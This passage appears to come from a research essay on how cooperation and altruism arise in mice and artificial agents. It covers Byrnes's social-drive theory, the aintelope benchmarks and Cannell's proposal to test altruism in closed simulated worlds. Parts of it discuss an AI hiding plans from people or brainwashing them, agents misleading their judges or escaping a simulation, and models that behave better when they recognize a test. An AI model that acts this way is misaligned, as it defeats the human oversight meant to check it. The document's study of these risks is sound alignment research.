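The random units are an important control, since damage to any part of a network might make an agent clumsy. The result for the hold units is the most convincing, because the agents still poked roughly as often, but at the wrong times. The result for the proceed units is harder to interpret because those units also responded to the agent's own distance from its square, so agents without them may have had trouble finding the square.

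The evidence from mice is also causal, but less specific. The drug did not reduce the mice's general interest in other mice. In another test, the researchers used light to silence the region for one second. Silencing it just before the mice poked reduced their success, but silencing it just afterwards did not affect the next trial. Both methods silenced neurons of every kind in the region, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the specific role of the partner-tracking neurons remains untested. *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* (2025) describes a similar result for another region, the medial prefrontal cortex. Disrupting it impaired cooperation most in animals that followed their partner's lead.

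Researchers can also add a mechanism instead of removing one. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same experiments, describes agents whose networks had two separate attention channels. Without instruction, one channel came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents handled new social situations better than agents with a single channel.

### Shared activity between opponents

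The same group had already compared mice and artificial agents in less cooperative settings. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded another region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, while pairs of mice interacted freely. They looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains. If $X$ and $Y$ are the recordings from the two mice, the method finds the weights $w_X$ and $w_Y$, each of length 1, that maximize

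$$\operatorname{cov}(Xw_X,\ Yw_Y).$$

Each set of weights combines many neurons into one signal. The method then searches for more pairs of signals, and the researchers kept the pairs that matched more closely than expected by chance. The remaining activity was unique to each mouse.

About 30% of the variation in inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, was shared between the brains, compared with about 5% in excitatory neurons. The recordings came from 3,331 inhibitory neurons in 14 pairs of mice and 9,006 excitatory neurons in 13 pairs. The shared patterns disappeared when a barrier separated the mice.

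Zhang and colleagues then trained ten pairs of artificial agents, again with 256-unit recurrent networks and PPO. In each pair, an "explorer" earned points for visiting new squares and a "chaser" for colliding with the explorer. Shared patterns developed in these agents' networks, but hardly any appeared in agents that earned nothing for social contact, even if they could see each other. Removing the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's network reduced its collisions and left it further from the explorer. Removing a similar amount of unrelated activity had no significant effect.

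UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* presents this as direct evidence that synchronized neural patterns drive social interaction. The evidence is direct for the agents, but Zhang and colleagues did not remove the patterns from mice, a step they describe as technically challenging.

Shared patterns are not a sign of cooperation, because an agent can use what it knows about a partner to help it or to catch it. The chaser and explorer had shared patterns even though they were opponents. In mice, the shared part of inhibitory activity was larger in pairs that spent more time attacking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting requires close attention to the other animal.

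### Why the task is not a dilemma

The mice and the artificial agents both learned to track a partner and wait for it, which supports convergence because a mouse brain and a network of 256 units have little in common. *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* (2026) reports that pairs of rats foraging together also relied on seeing each other. But there are few other ways to succeed at the poking task. When Jiang and colleagues trained agents without information about their partners, the agents learned to get water alone but not to coordinate. The researchers also looked for the same behaviours and the same kinds of neural activity in mice and agents, which made similarities easier to find than differences.

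More importantly, the task tests coordination, not willingness to give something up for someone else. It is at most a very mild stag hunt, because an agent that pokes alone loses only 0.5 points. If we ignore the small time penalty, poking is worthwhile whenever the partner has more than about a one in ten chance of poking too. No agent can earn more than the 4 points for success by exploiting its partner.

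Coordination also depended on both partners benefiting. Jiang and colleagues let one mouse drink freely before a session with its thirsty partner. The mouse that had drunk poked much less, which prevented its partner from getting water. This is expected if cooperation is instrumental, though the mouse may not have known that its partner depended on it. In the artificial version, one agent received random rewards unrelated to poking, and the pair never learned to coordinate.

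In another ten pairs of mice, one mouse got water whenever it poked, while the other got water only if they poked together. The second mouse succeeded no more often than expected by chance. Its partner could have helped by waiting, but the second mouse could also have succeeded by poking when its partner did, so the difficulty of coordinating may explain the failure as much as the partner's indifference.

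The group's work suggests that success at coordination does not carry over to social dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary agents trained with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the poking agents, take each other's coins in the Coin Game.

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) got agents to cooperate in the Coin Game by adding a reward for reciprocity. Each agent keeps a balance of how much its partner has helped it minus how much it has helped its partner. Its extra reward for an action is this balance multiplied by the action's effect on the partner's expected reward. With a balance of 2, an action that helps the partner by 0.5 adds 1 to the agent's reward, and an action that harms the partner by 0.5 subtracts 1. When the balance is negative, harming the partner increases the agent's reward.

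Two such agents learned to collect their own coins. In Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner paired with one of these agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for steady cooperation. As in Morri and colleagues' experiments, only the ordinary learner's cooperation was emergent, because the designers had built reciprocity into its partner.

Rodents also seem to find dilemmas harder. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, rats in repeated prisoner's dilemmas commonly end up mostly defecting. Some rats cooperated with each other in almost half the rounds, but their choices did not fit either tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift.

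### Adding a temptation

A second poking hole for each mouse would turn the task into a dilemma. Each mouse would have a private hole and a shared hole, which would work best when both mice used their shared holes within 0.75 seconds of each other. The table shows how many drops of water a mouse would get.

| The mouse's choice | Partner uses its shared hole | Partner uses its private hole |
|---|---|---|
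| Shared hole | 3 | 0 |
| Private hole | 5 | 1 |

These are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The artificial agents could play the same game for points. The experimenters would have to hide each mouse's choice until both had poked, since otherwise a mouse could wait to see what its partner did.

The exact payoffs affect how an animal's choices can be interpreted. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) describes an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which two rats got one food pellet each if neither pressed a lever and nothing if both did. If only one pressed, it got five pellets and the other got none. Two rats that took turns pressing would average 2.5 pellets each per trial, more than the one pellet they would get by never pressing. A rat that pressed might therefore have been exploiting its partner or taking its turn. With the payoffs in the table, taking turns also averages 2.5,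 but steady cooperation gives 3.

Giving each mouse a new partner in every trial would remove the threat of retaliation. Pairs that had already learned to poke together would be good subjects, because poor timing could not then explain a switch to the private hole. Researchers could also disable the partner-tracking units in agents trained on this version, to test whether the agents used them to time a joint poke or to choose when to exploit a partner.

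## The aintelope project and human-like social instincts

Jiang and colleagues' mice did little for a thirsty partner once they had drunk, though a person in their position might well have helped. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organization Astera, thinks that human kindness rests on innate drives that make other people's happiness and approval rewarding in themselves. These drives need suitable life experience to develop into kindness, but he thinks experience alone would not produce it. A volunteer project called aintelope began in 2022 to test such ideas in simulated worlds. It has led to a set of benchmarks. Its members have not published an experiment that adds or removes a social drive, but two other researchers have.

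### A reward function written by genes

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns throughout life. Genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of its main jobs is to act as a reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good.

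Social drives are harder to explain this way than hunger. A person has to learn who a particular friend is and what her sarcasm means, so genes cannot link those particular thoughts to a reward. Byrnes suggests that genes supply crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, and that the brain uses these to learn to recognize when it is thinking about a person, even one who is absent. The theory is speculative, and neuroscientists have not identified the groups of neurons it requires.

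*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the resulting rewards by whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you.

| The other person is | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they think well of you and bad if they don't |
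| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also makes them want to avoid noticing it, because ignoring a friend's pain removes the unpleasant feeling too. They may also persuade themselves that the sufferer is unimportant or is doing fine.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces helpfulness, status-seeking and norm-following to Approval Reward. Imagining an admired person's reaction gives a weak version of the reward, and Byrnes guesses that people may do this thousands of times a day. This habit leads to pride, so someone whose friends admire honesty comes to enjoy being honest even when those friends are absent.

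In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which of these drives to build into a brain-like AI, which learns on the same principles as the brain. Designers could probably leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. But a very powerful system with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, because it might drug everyone into permanent bliss. Approval Reward instead encourages respect for what people say they want.

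### Could upbringing be enough?

Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving human family, a common suggestion, would not be enough if the AI lacked human drives. He notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, which lack those drives, sometimes with gruesome results. Experience still matters, as the effects of severe childhood neglect show. But an agent that never stops learning will eventually settle into whatever behavior suits its reward function and current surroundings.

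One commenter on Byrnes's work proposed that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward for it. The commenter compared this to object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, which infants might pick up because everyone around them takes it for granted. Byrnes doubts the comparison. He notes that the role of culture is hard to test because no child has grown up among adults who think hidden objects vanish, and that newly hatched chicks behave as if they understood object permanence without any exposure to other animals. His more important objection is that people in every culture know they could be unkind in any encounter, so something has to make them prefer kindness. He adds that people copy others because they want to, often out of admiration, which depends on a social drive. The commenter accepted the general point but still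 thought that early imitation might shape the drives.

Another commenter argued that people in well-run societies learn that harming others seldom benefits them, and then come to regard harm as wrong, so they don't betray one another as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes objected that most useful rules never become moral ones. Using a bookmark is nearly always sensible, but a reader with a fragile book will skip the bookmark without hesitation. If people treat honesty differently, usefulness cannot fully explain why. The commenter answered that people moralize the rules they are taught to see as moral, perhaps because doing so makes them more trustworthy partners.

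Byrnes's reply is persuasive about why an agent would need a motive to be kind, but less so about how long a learned habit of kindness would last without one. That depends on how fast the agent learns and how often it tries other behavior.

Evidence from people cannot easily separate the effects of drives from those of upbringing. Byrnes attributes sociopathy partly to weak Approval Reward, which would explain why sociopaths readily try to win pity where others would feel embarrassed. One commenter draws the opposite conclusion from psychopaths, saying that many learned their behaviour in abusive homes and can behave well in stable surroundings. People who differ in their drives usually differ in their upbringing too, but in a simulation an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed.

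### What aintelope planned and what it has published

Three people from Hamburg started aintelope in response to Byrnes's call for research on human social instincts. Within a few months they had a toy world and a simple learning agent, built with PettingZoo, a software package for multi-agent reinforcement learning. They had also collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other fields. They announced four aims:

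1. Show that a fairly simple set of instincts can produce complex behaviour in a single agent.
2. Find out whether agents with instincts need much less training than agents without them.
3. Extend the simulation to groups.
4. Show that a few instincts can produce prosocial behaviour.

Ideally, the agents would end up behaving as if they valued altruism or honesty.

The *aintelope project update* of early 2024 mentions work on agents with several instincts and experiments on faster learning, but gives no results. The founders kept their code private because they thought it might be dangerous, and the group later wrote a policy on hazardous information, so some findings may be unpublished. Until September 2023 everyone involved was a volunteer. The Foresight Institute then funded two members, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas, for six months.

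The main published work from the project is a set of benchmarks that Pihlakas (2024) describes in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*. Pyykkö co-authored the early versions, and several other aintelope members contributed code. The environment is a grid with five by five usable squares. Many of the tasks concern homeostasis, the regulation of needs such as food and water, where too much is as bad as too little. In Food Sharing, two agents need the same food tile, and only one can eat at a time.

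Pihlakas trained standard algorithms from scratch for about a million steps, 100 times on each task, and then tested them on new maps. The table shows average scores for a deep Q-network, a small language model from 2024, an agent that moves at random, and an agent with hand-written rules. The language model had only one trial per task.

| Task | Random | Deep Q-network | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
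|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat neither too little nor too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food regrows only if some remains | 9.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Two agents share one food tile | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The deep Q-network was excellent at collecting food but no better than chance at eating the right amount. In the regrowth task, the random agent did best because it took so long to find any food that the food had time to spread.

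The low scores for sharing are not good evidence that the agents were selfish. The deep Q-network's score rose from −81.79 to −5.50 when it was tested on the map it had trained on, so unfamiliar maps caused much of its difficulty. High scores would not have shown emergent cooperation either, because an agent earns points in this task whenever it lets the other one eat.

The benchmarks contribute a little to the third aim, since Food Sharing has two agents. They are also relevant to the first aim, but mostly because they show how badly ordinary learners handle several simple needs. The project has published no comparison of training times with and without instincts, and no evidence that a few instincts produce prosocial behaviour. When Pihlakas revised the work in November 2025, the plans included a test of whether an agent with more power will seize a better reward at another's expense.

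### Switching a drive on and off

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, ran an experiment much closer to what Byrnes's theory calls for. They based it on studies of capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can do nothing. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step and then stays hungry until it eats.

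The Possessor's reward is the fall in a quantity called its drive, $D$, which is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the same learner, trained with PPO:

| Version | Sees the partner's hunger | Drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $D_{\text{self}}$ | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | $D_{\text{self}}$ | Rarely shared |
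| Affective empathy | No | $D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$ | Shared often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | $D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$ | Shared mainly when the partner was hungry |

A short calculation explains the last row. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which is worth 1.47 to the Possessor. A well-fed Possessor that gives up a meal has a 10% risk of hunger, an expected loss of 0.29, so sharing is worthwhile. If the partner is already fed, passing food only saves it from the same 10% risk, which is worth 0.15 to the Possessor, so eating is better.

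The pattern was the same in a larger world where the Possessor had to carry food across a row of squares. Here Yoshida and Man also removed the Possessor's direct access to its partner's needs. Each agent's inner state produced an outward expression, a list of five numbers. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and then applied what it had learned to its partner's. Possessors that could read their partner's state but had no drive to improve it kept the pair alive for about 350 steps, roughly as long as a partner survives without food. With the drive alone, pairs lasted about 2,100 steps, and with both the drive and a view of the partner's state, they lasted between 2,600 and 2,800.

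This is good evidence that knowing about another's need does not make a learner respond to it. The positive result is less surprising, because the designers chose a drive that made sharing the best policy. Wang and colleagues' evolved rewards are better evidence about whether competition would produce such a drive.

The partner could neither reward nor punish the Possessor, so the experiment also involved an extreme imbalance of power. The Possessor still shared because its drive responded directly to the partner's hunger. This drive closely resembles Sympathy Reward, but the experiment included nothing like Approval Reward, which is more vulnerable because it depends on other people's opinions. The Possessor also could not avoid the effects of its partner's hunger. If it had been able to turn away, it might have learned to do that instead of sharing.

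### Kindness when nobody can object

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether Approval Reward would keep a very powerful AI kind. He sets out both sides in the *Notes* as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks people behave well largely because others might find out if they didn't. Byrnes admits that he is honest partly because he imagines being caught when he is tempted to lie. That fear has some basis among people of similar power, but a superintelligent AI could make plans that people would have no realistic chance of discovering. An AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

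The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which needs no audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Fear of disapproval also doesn't easily explain why Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public.

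The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional support from real approval and real shame, since people often go wrong in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power as Singapore's leader for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly humble. Perhaps designers could also adjust an AI to need less outside support than people do.

Invented numbers make the disagreement more precise. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by stealing food and loses 20 if others catch it. It then gains on average from stealing whenever the chance of being caught is below one in four. If pride adds a loss of 6 points for any theft, seen or unseen, stealing is always a net loss. But pride is a learned prediction of disapproval. If every unnoticed theft weakens it by a tenth, two such thefts reduce the loss from pride to 4.86 points, and stealing in secret becomes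 a net gain. An agent that explores at random will eventually commit those two thefts, even though each one loses it points.

A designer could prevent this by freezing the prediction after childhood. The agent might then fail to recognize new kinds of theft, because its understanding of the world would keep changing while its sense of shame stayed fixed. Byrnes calls this choice a dilemma and leans towards letting the prediction keep learning, as it does in people.

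Byrnes concludes that some kindness can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way. An agent that takes up honesty because people it admires approve of it may learn only to *seem* honest, since seeming honest earns approval. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the agent already enjoys. For example, a person who hates being confused may come to admire clear thinkers, and then take pride in being truthful. Byrnes says this describes his own temperament, and concedes that it looks like a convoluted way to build an honest machine.

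### Removing the drives one at a time

An experiment on the whole theory would need both drives, a childhood and a change in power:

1. Give the same learner four reward functions: one with neither drive, one with Sympathy Reward, one with Approval Reward and one with both.
2. Raise all four kinds of agent in the same world, among companions of similar strength who can see what they do and refuse to help those who don't share.
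3. Move each agent to a world where it controls all the food, is stronger than everyone else together, and cannot be seen.
4. Let it keep learning, and record how much it shares at first and after a long time.

A fifth group would train with both drives and lose them just before the move. This would extend Baker's test, in which agents lost their random drives, by letting the group keep learning long afterwards.

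| Agents | Prediction if kindness needs innate drives | Prediction if agents absorb kindness from upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drive | Share among equals if it pays, and stop after the move | Keep sharing |
| Sympathy Reward | Keep sharing, or learn to ignore the others' hunger | Keep sharing |
| Approval Reward | Keep sharing only if pride outlasts real approval | Keep sharing |
| Both drives, removed before the move | Stop once they learn that sharing brings no reward | Keep sharing |

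The agents with neither drive matter most for the dispute between convergence and contingency. Supporters of convergence would expect these agents to learn to share among equals, while supporters of contingency would expect this to depend on details such as how well their companions can see. Both could accept that the agents would stop sharing after the move, since Millidge's argument also assumes a rough balance of power. If they did stop, their earlier sharing would have been instrumental.

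Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. Agents raised alone would show whether the drives work without experience, which Byrnes doubts. Another group should receive extra rewards of the same size at random moments, because any additional reward might change how an agent explores. The agents should be able to look away from one another. Before testing for kindness, the experimenter should check that the agents can feed themselves, which Pihlakas's learners often could not do.

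Yoshida and Man's results suggest that Sympathy Reward could be tested with small networks in this way. Pride is harder to test, because an agent needs some idea of how it looks to others before it can care about that when alone. Such an agent may also be able to suspect that the experimenter is watching, a problem that Jacob Cannell's proposal for closed simulated worlds is meant to avoid.

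## Cannell's proposal to test altruism in closed simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, proposed in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that researchers raise small societies of brain-like agents in a closed simulation, or "simbox" (short for "simulation sandbox"). "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The agents would have no concept of a computer, so they would be unlikely to suspect they were in a simulation. Human judges would score how far each agent acted to further the others' goals. The post outlines a design and reports no experiments.

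### An agent that starts out selfish

Cannell's agent begins with a selfish drive for empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. One standard definition is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S').$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is what it observes afterwards, and $I$ measures in bits how much the action reveals about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions in situation $s$. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. For example, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits in the middle of a room. In a corner, where two of the steps are blocked, it has about 1.6 bits, and a dead agent has zero.

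Cannell thinks any strong learner needs a drive to seek skills, allies and resources. These are useful for almost any long-term goal, so an agent that seeks them can learn a great deal without a designer rewarding each step. But an agent that never pursued anything else would be dangerous.

In the second stage, the agent learns to model other agents. To predict its companions' actions well, it has to learn what they want. Cannell expects it to learn this as a by-product of a social upbringing. But knowing what others want is not enough to make an agent help them. Yoshida and Man's Possessor saw its partner's hunger and still rarely shared.

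The third stage therefore links the agent's model of what others want to its own utility, the quantity it tries to increase. The right place to make this link is hard to find because the model forms only after years of experience, among billions of learned connections, and in a different place in each agent.

Cannell's solution is correlation-guided proxy matching. The designer builds in a proxy, which is a crude detector like those in Byrnes's theory. It responds at roughly the same times as the learned circuit will. When the two are often active together, the system identifies the learned circuit and connects to it. Cannell thinks brains do this. A newborn's innate face detector responds to little more than a smiley-face pattern, which is enough to locate the much better face circuits that develop later. For empathy, the innate cues might include facial expressions, pupil size and tone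 of voice.

Matching can go wrong if an agent's childhood is unusual, just as a young bird can imprint on the wrong animal. Suppose the proxy for distress responds to crying, and the agent's companions make no other loud noises. The agent's learned circuits for suffering and for noise would then match the proxy equally well. An agent that connected to the noise circuit might grow up wanting its companions to be quiet.

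Cannell also suggests a way to skip the crude cues: train a first set of agents in a simple world, find the circuits that represent other agents' goals, and build those circuits into the next set as the proxy. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes calls this a good idea that might not work. He also expects human social instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps 30 separate reactions rather than the five Cannell might expect.

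Cannell gives no formula for the change from selfishness to altruism, but a simple version is

$$U = (1-\lambda)\,E_{\text{self}} + \lambda \sum_j w_j\,\hat{E}_j.$$

$\hat{E}_j$ is the agent's estimate of agent $j$'s empowerment, the weights $w_j$ sum to 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 in infancy towards 1 in adulthood. Altruistic companions would get more weight. If $\lambda$ rises too early, the agent may stop learning before it understands anyone, and if it rises too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish.

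The formula uses others' empowerment because it is easier to estimate than their particular wishes, and increasing it helps them whatever they want. Byrnes objects that people want power partly to use it up, as when they spend their savings on something they enjoy. An AI that always wanted people to be empowered later would never want them to spend anything, and might try to change their desires. Cannell replies that designers could set a date for handing over power and have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly. An AI with this flaw might seem altruistic in a simbox until its companions had something to spend.

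### Scoring altruism

An agent's choices reveal its altruism only when its interests differ from others', so world designers would steer agents into such situations. Random panels of people, able to read the agents' past and present thoughts, would judge what each agent did. Narrow AI systems would learn to predict the panels' ratings so that scoring could cover many more decisions. Cannell expects scores to fluctuate, especially in young agents, because even very altruistic adults may have been selfish children.

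The agents never receive the scores. If they were rewarded for high scores, they could learn to please the judges instead of helping one another. But researchers would still use the scores to choose between designs, so some pressure to look good would remain. Suppose that one design in 100 is altruistic and always passes, and that 5% of the selfish designs also pass, by luck or because they mislead the judges. About five selfish designs would then pass for every altruistic one. A second test would remove most of them if its errors were independent of the first test's, but none if the same weakness in the judges let them through again.

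The most promising designs would face a final choice. One agent wins its world's struggle for survival, acquires overwhelming magical power, and must choose between two outcomes:

- It dies, and all the other agents come back to life with permanent powers of their own.
- It rules forever, and all the others stay dead.

This choice represents the one a superintelligent AI might face about humanity. Conquering the simulated world would not by itself count against an agent. Cannell explained in a comment that an altruist might do so to stop someone worse, and that the test depends on what the agent does next.

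The final choice is demanding. Suppose that ruling is worth 50 to the winner and revival is worth 10 to each of 20 others. With equal weights in the formula above, the winner gives up its life only if $10\lambda > 50(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.83. If the formula added up the others' gains instead of averaging them, $\lambda$ would only have to exceed 0.2. A winner that keeps its power may therefore still care somewhat about others, and its choice may depend on how the designer combined their interests.

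The losing agents can also judge the winners. The researchers would run several worlds in parallel and, at the end, copy out all the losers, living or dead. The losers would then inspect the worlds and choose one to be revived in. If many of them choose a winner's world, that winner has presumably treated others well. Cannell compares this to the VCG mechanism, an economic method that measures a decision by how much it helps or harms everyone else. But a popular world may only be the least bad. If 60 of 90 losers choose the same one of three tyrannies, its ruler scores highest without being kind. Letting the losers refuse all the worlds would reveal this.

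### From a text game to a world of magic

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Agents would type commands, including speech to one another, and the model would describe what each agent saw. (Researchers have since built similar simulated towns of language models.) A more complex simbox might resemble *Minecraft*, and the most complex would look as real as *The Matrix*, usually in a fantasy setting. Magic would replace technology. Learning it would be a hard intellectual puzzle and would make agents more powerful. Spells could stand in for nuclear weapons or resurrection.

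Cannell expects computer memory to limit these societies. He estimated in 2022 that an agent the size of a human brain needs about 10 terabytes, nearly 1,000 times what one graphics chip then held. A cluster of 1,000 chips could run between 100 and 1,000 agents, but only if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. Cannell warns that too much sharing would produce a "hivemind", and suggests putting near-copies in separate worlds. Such sharing matters for the dispute about cooperation because agents that share most of a mind may also share most of their goals. Wang and colleagues' agents cooperated in random groups when they shared a reward network, but not when each had its own.

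One commenter doubted that agents could learn enough without the internet, because the simulation would have to recreate the experience that produced a civilization's knowledge. Cannell answered that an agent needs about 20 years of experience, which a hundred copies learning in parallel could gain in about ten weeks. He also said the world would take little compute to simulate compared with the minds in it. He estimated that using simboxes would add the cost of one training run, or less than $10 million.

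### What the results could show about contingency

Cannell aims to find a design that works. He thinks that intelligence and the drive for empowerment arise in much the same form wherever minds become capable, but that altruism needs an added mechanism. Purely selfish intelligence is the simpler design, he writes, and "perhaps a stronger attractor". Because the designer builds in the link to others' utility, an altruistic agent with that link would be weak evidence that altruism emerges on its own. A control group of agents with the same minds and upbringing but no link would make the experiment much more informative.

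| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Winners without the link revive the others | Convergence, even without a balance of power |
| Agents without the link cooperate until one wins, and the winner keeps its power | Instrumental cooperation |
| Agents with the link stay altruistic as they become more capable, in every architecture | Altruism that needs the link but does not depend on the rest of the design |
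| The link works in some architectures and fails in others | Contingency on the architecture |
| Altruism fades as agents with the link become more capable | A link that works only in weaker agents |

Researchers would need to run many worlds, because each produces only one winner. Even if 20 winners in a row revived the others, up to 14% of winners might still choose to rule. This is the same calculation as for 20 training runs that all end in defection.

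Winners are also an unrepresentative sample of the agents. If half the agents are altruists but a selfish agent is three times as likely to win as an altruist, only a quarter of the winners will be altruists. Comparing the proportion of altruists among the winners with the proportion among the starting agents would test Millidge's argument directly, since competition favours altruism only if the proportion is higher among the winners.

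### From the simulation to reality

In comments before his own post, Byrnes said he strongly favoured sandbox tests but did not think they were enough, because developers would train the final AI from scratch in the real world with the same code, and code that produced a kind agent in the simbox might produce a dangerous one outside it. Cannell agreed that a test cannot replace a good design, just as a set of labelled photographs did not by itself give computers human-level vision. He thought a wide enough range of worlds would cover the differences that matter, because intelligence and altruism do not depend on the details of physics.

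Byrnes distinguishes two ways to use a simbox. Researchers with a theory of why their design should be altruistic can use it to check that theory, including the specific ways the design might fail. Researchers without a theory can only adjust the design until the agents behave well. The second approach is riskier because nobody knows which differences between the simulation and reality matter. Cannell expects to rely mostly on tinkering, as deep learning researchers have done, though Byrnes thinks the plan contains more theory than Cannell admits.

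Byrnes worries most that the simulated agents, unlike the real AI, will know nothing about computation. Their ignorance makes the test safe, because they cannot plan an escape from a computer, but nobody can say how knowing about computation would change the real AI's goals. Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are about as kind as people born 2,000 years earlier, and that a good design should cope with the same change in knowledge. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because people in both periods depended on others of similar strength and could not copy themselves or rewrite their own minds.

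The real AI would also have to care about humans, whom it would not have met in the simbox. Cannell does not think the simulation needs human inhabitants, because the agents should learn to value whatever other agents they find. Byrnes doubts that agency is so easy to recognize. A simple animatronic robot gives him a strong impression of a mind, but it would be a mistake for an AI to try to empower such robots.

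Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the proposal in *Blog post review* (2022), worried that agents in a small, poor world would have smaller ambitions than an AI in ours. Cannell answered that games already create enormous universes with little computing power. It is harder to represent an agent that makes itself smarter. Another commenter imagined a potion that doubles an agent's intelligence, and pointed out that researchers could simulate its effect only if they had much more computing power or already knew a better algorithm. Cannell said they could add new algorithms as they found them, and that there may be few left to find because brains are already efficient. If he is wrong about that, the simbox would miss the period when an AI's power over others grows fastest.

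### Agents that suspect a test

Cannell is not very worried that agents will work out that they are in a simulation. He argues that they would have no words for the idea, and that their senses would suit the simulated world so well that ours would look unreal to them. He adds that even a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would at best become a Plato.

He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward the good has a selfish reason to be good. Suppose ruling the world is worth 50 points to a winner and a place in heaven is worth 1,000. A completely selfish winner will sacrifice itself if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that heaven exists and admits those who do. Human cultures have invented judgement after death many times, so simulated ones might too. Cannell would write belief systems that leave out such judgement, or in which the afterlife depends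 on something unrelated to altruism. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which showed little interest in an afterlife. Researchers could also measure the problem by giving matched societies different religions. If winners were much kinder where a god rewarded altruism, part of their kindness would be aimed at the reward.

Test awareness is a real problem with today's language models. Frontier models often recognize evaluations, sometimes remark on this in their reasoning, and in some cases behave better as a result. A good score may then show only how a model acts when it thinks it is being tested. These models have read a great deal about AI and how people test it, which is the knowledge Cannell would withhold, so using his method would require training new models without it. Cannell did not expect language models of the 2022 kind to lead to human-level AI, and told a commenter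 to forget about them and think of agents that learn in games, but the most capable systems of 2026 do learn from human writing.

Withholding knowledge from the agents makes the test more trustworthy but less like the real situation. Reading the agents' minds could help, since judges might notice if an agent that knew more became suspicious. But Cannell thinks it may take too many resources to examine every important decision closely, and Byrnes points out that an inner monologue can leave out important thoughts or use words with private meanings.

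### What the researchers would owe their agents

The researchers would put human-like minds in a harsh world where most of them die, and would deceive them about why. The agents could not consent, because explaining the test would ruin it. The researchers would also shut down less useful worlds to free computing power for others. If the agents can suffer, the moral harm could be very large, and it would grow as the agents became more like people and the results more informative.

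Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible. He argues that an agent needs some outcomes to be worse than others, but perhaps not the kind of suffering that drives people to suicide, which an agent seeking only empowerment would never choose. He would also store every agent of moral worth and revive it later. He estimated in 2022 that storage costs about $100 a year per agent, and that a future mind running on 10 watts, like a brain, would use about $10 of electricity a year. Running 100 billion such minds would therefore cost about $1 trillion a year.

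Revival might make up for an early death, but it would not undo the suffering before it, and it depends on people keeping a promise long after they have the results they wanted. Cannell's general rule is to treat simulated minds as we would want to be treated in their place, but he weighs this against the danger that untested AI poses to everyone else. Early experiments could use small networks in a text game or a simple grid to test whether proxy matching works at all, with much less risk of creating anything that suffers.

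## Language-model agents that gave up their own scores

Cannell designed simulated worlds to test whether an agent would give up its own interests for others. In July 2026, some language-model agents at OpenAI made a similar sacrifice during an evaluation with a different purpose. Each agent had its own task and score, but some risked or abandoned their tasks to help other agents. It is not obvious why training for reward would produce agents that do this.

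### What the agents did

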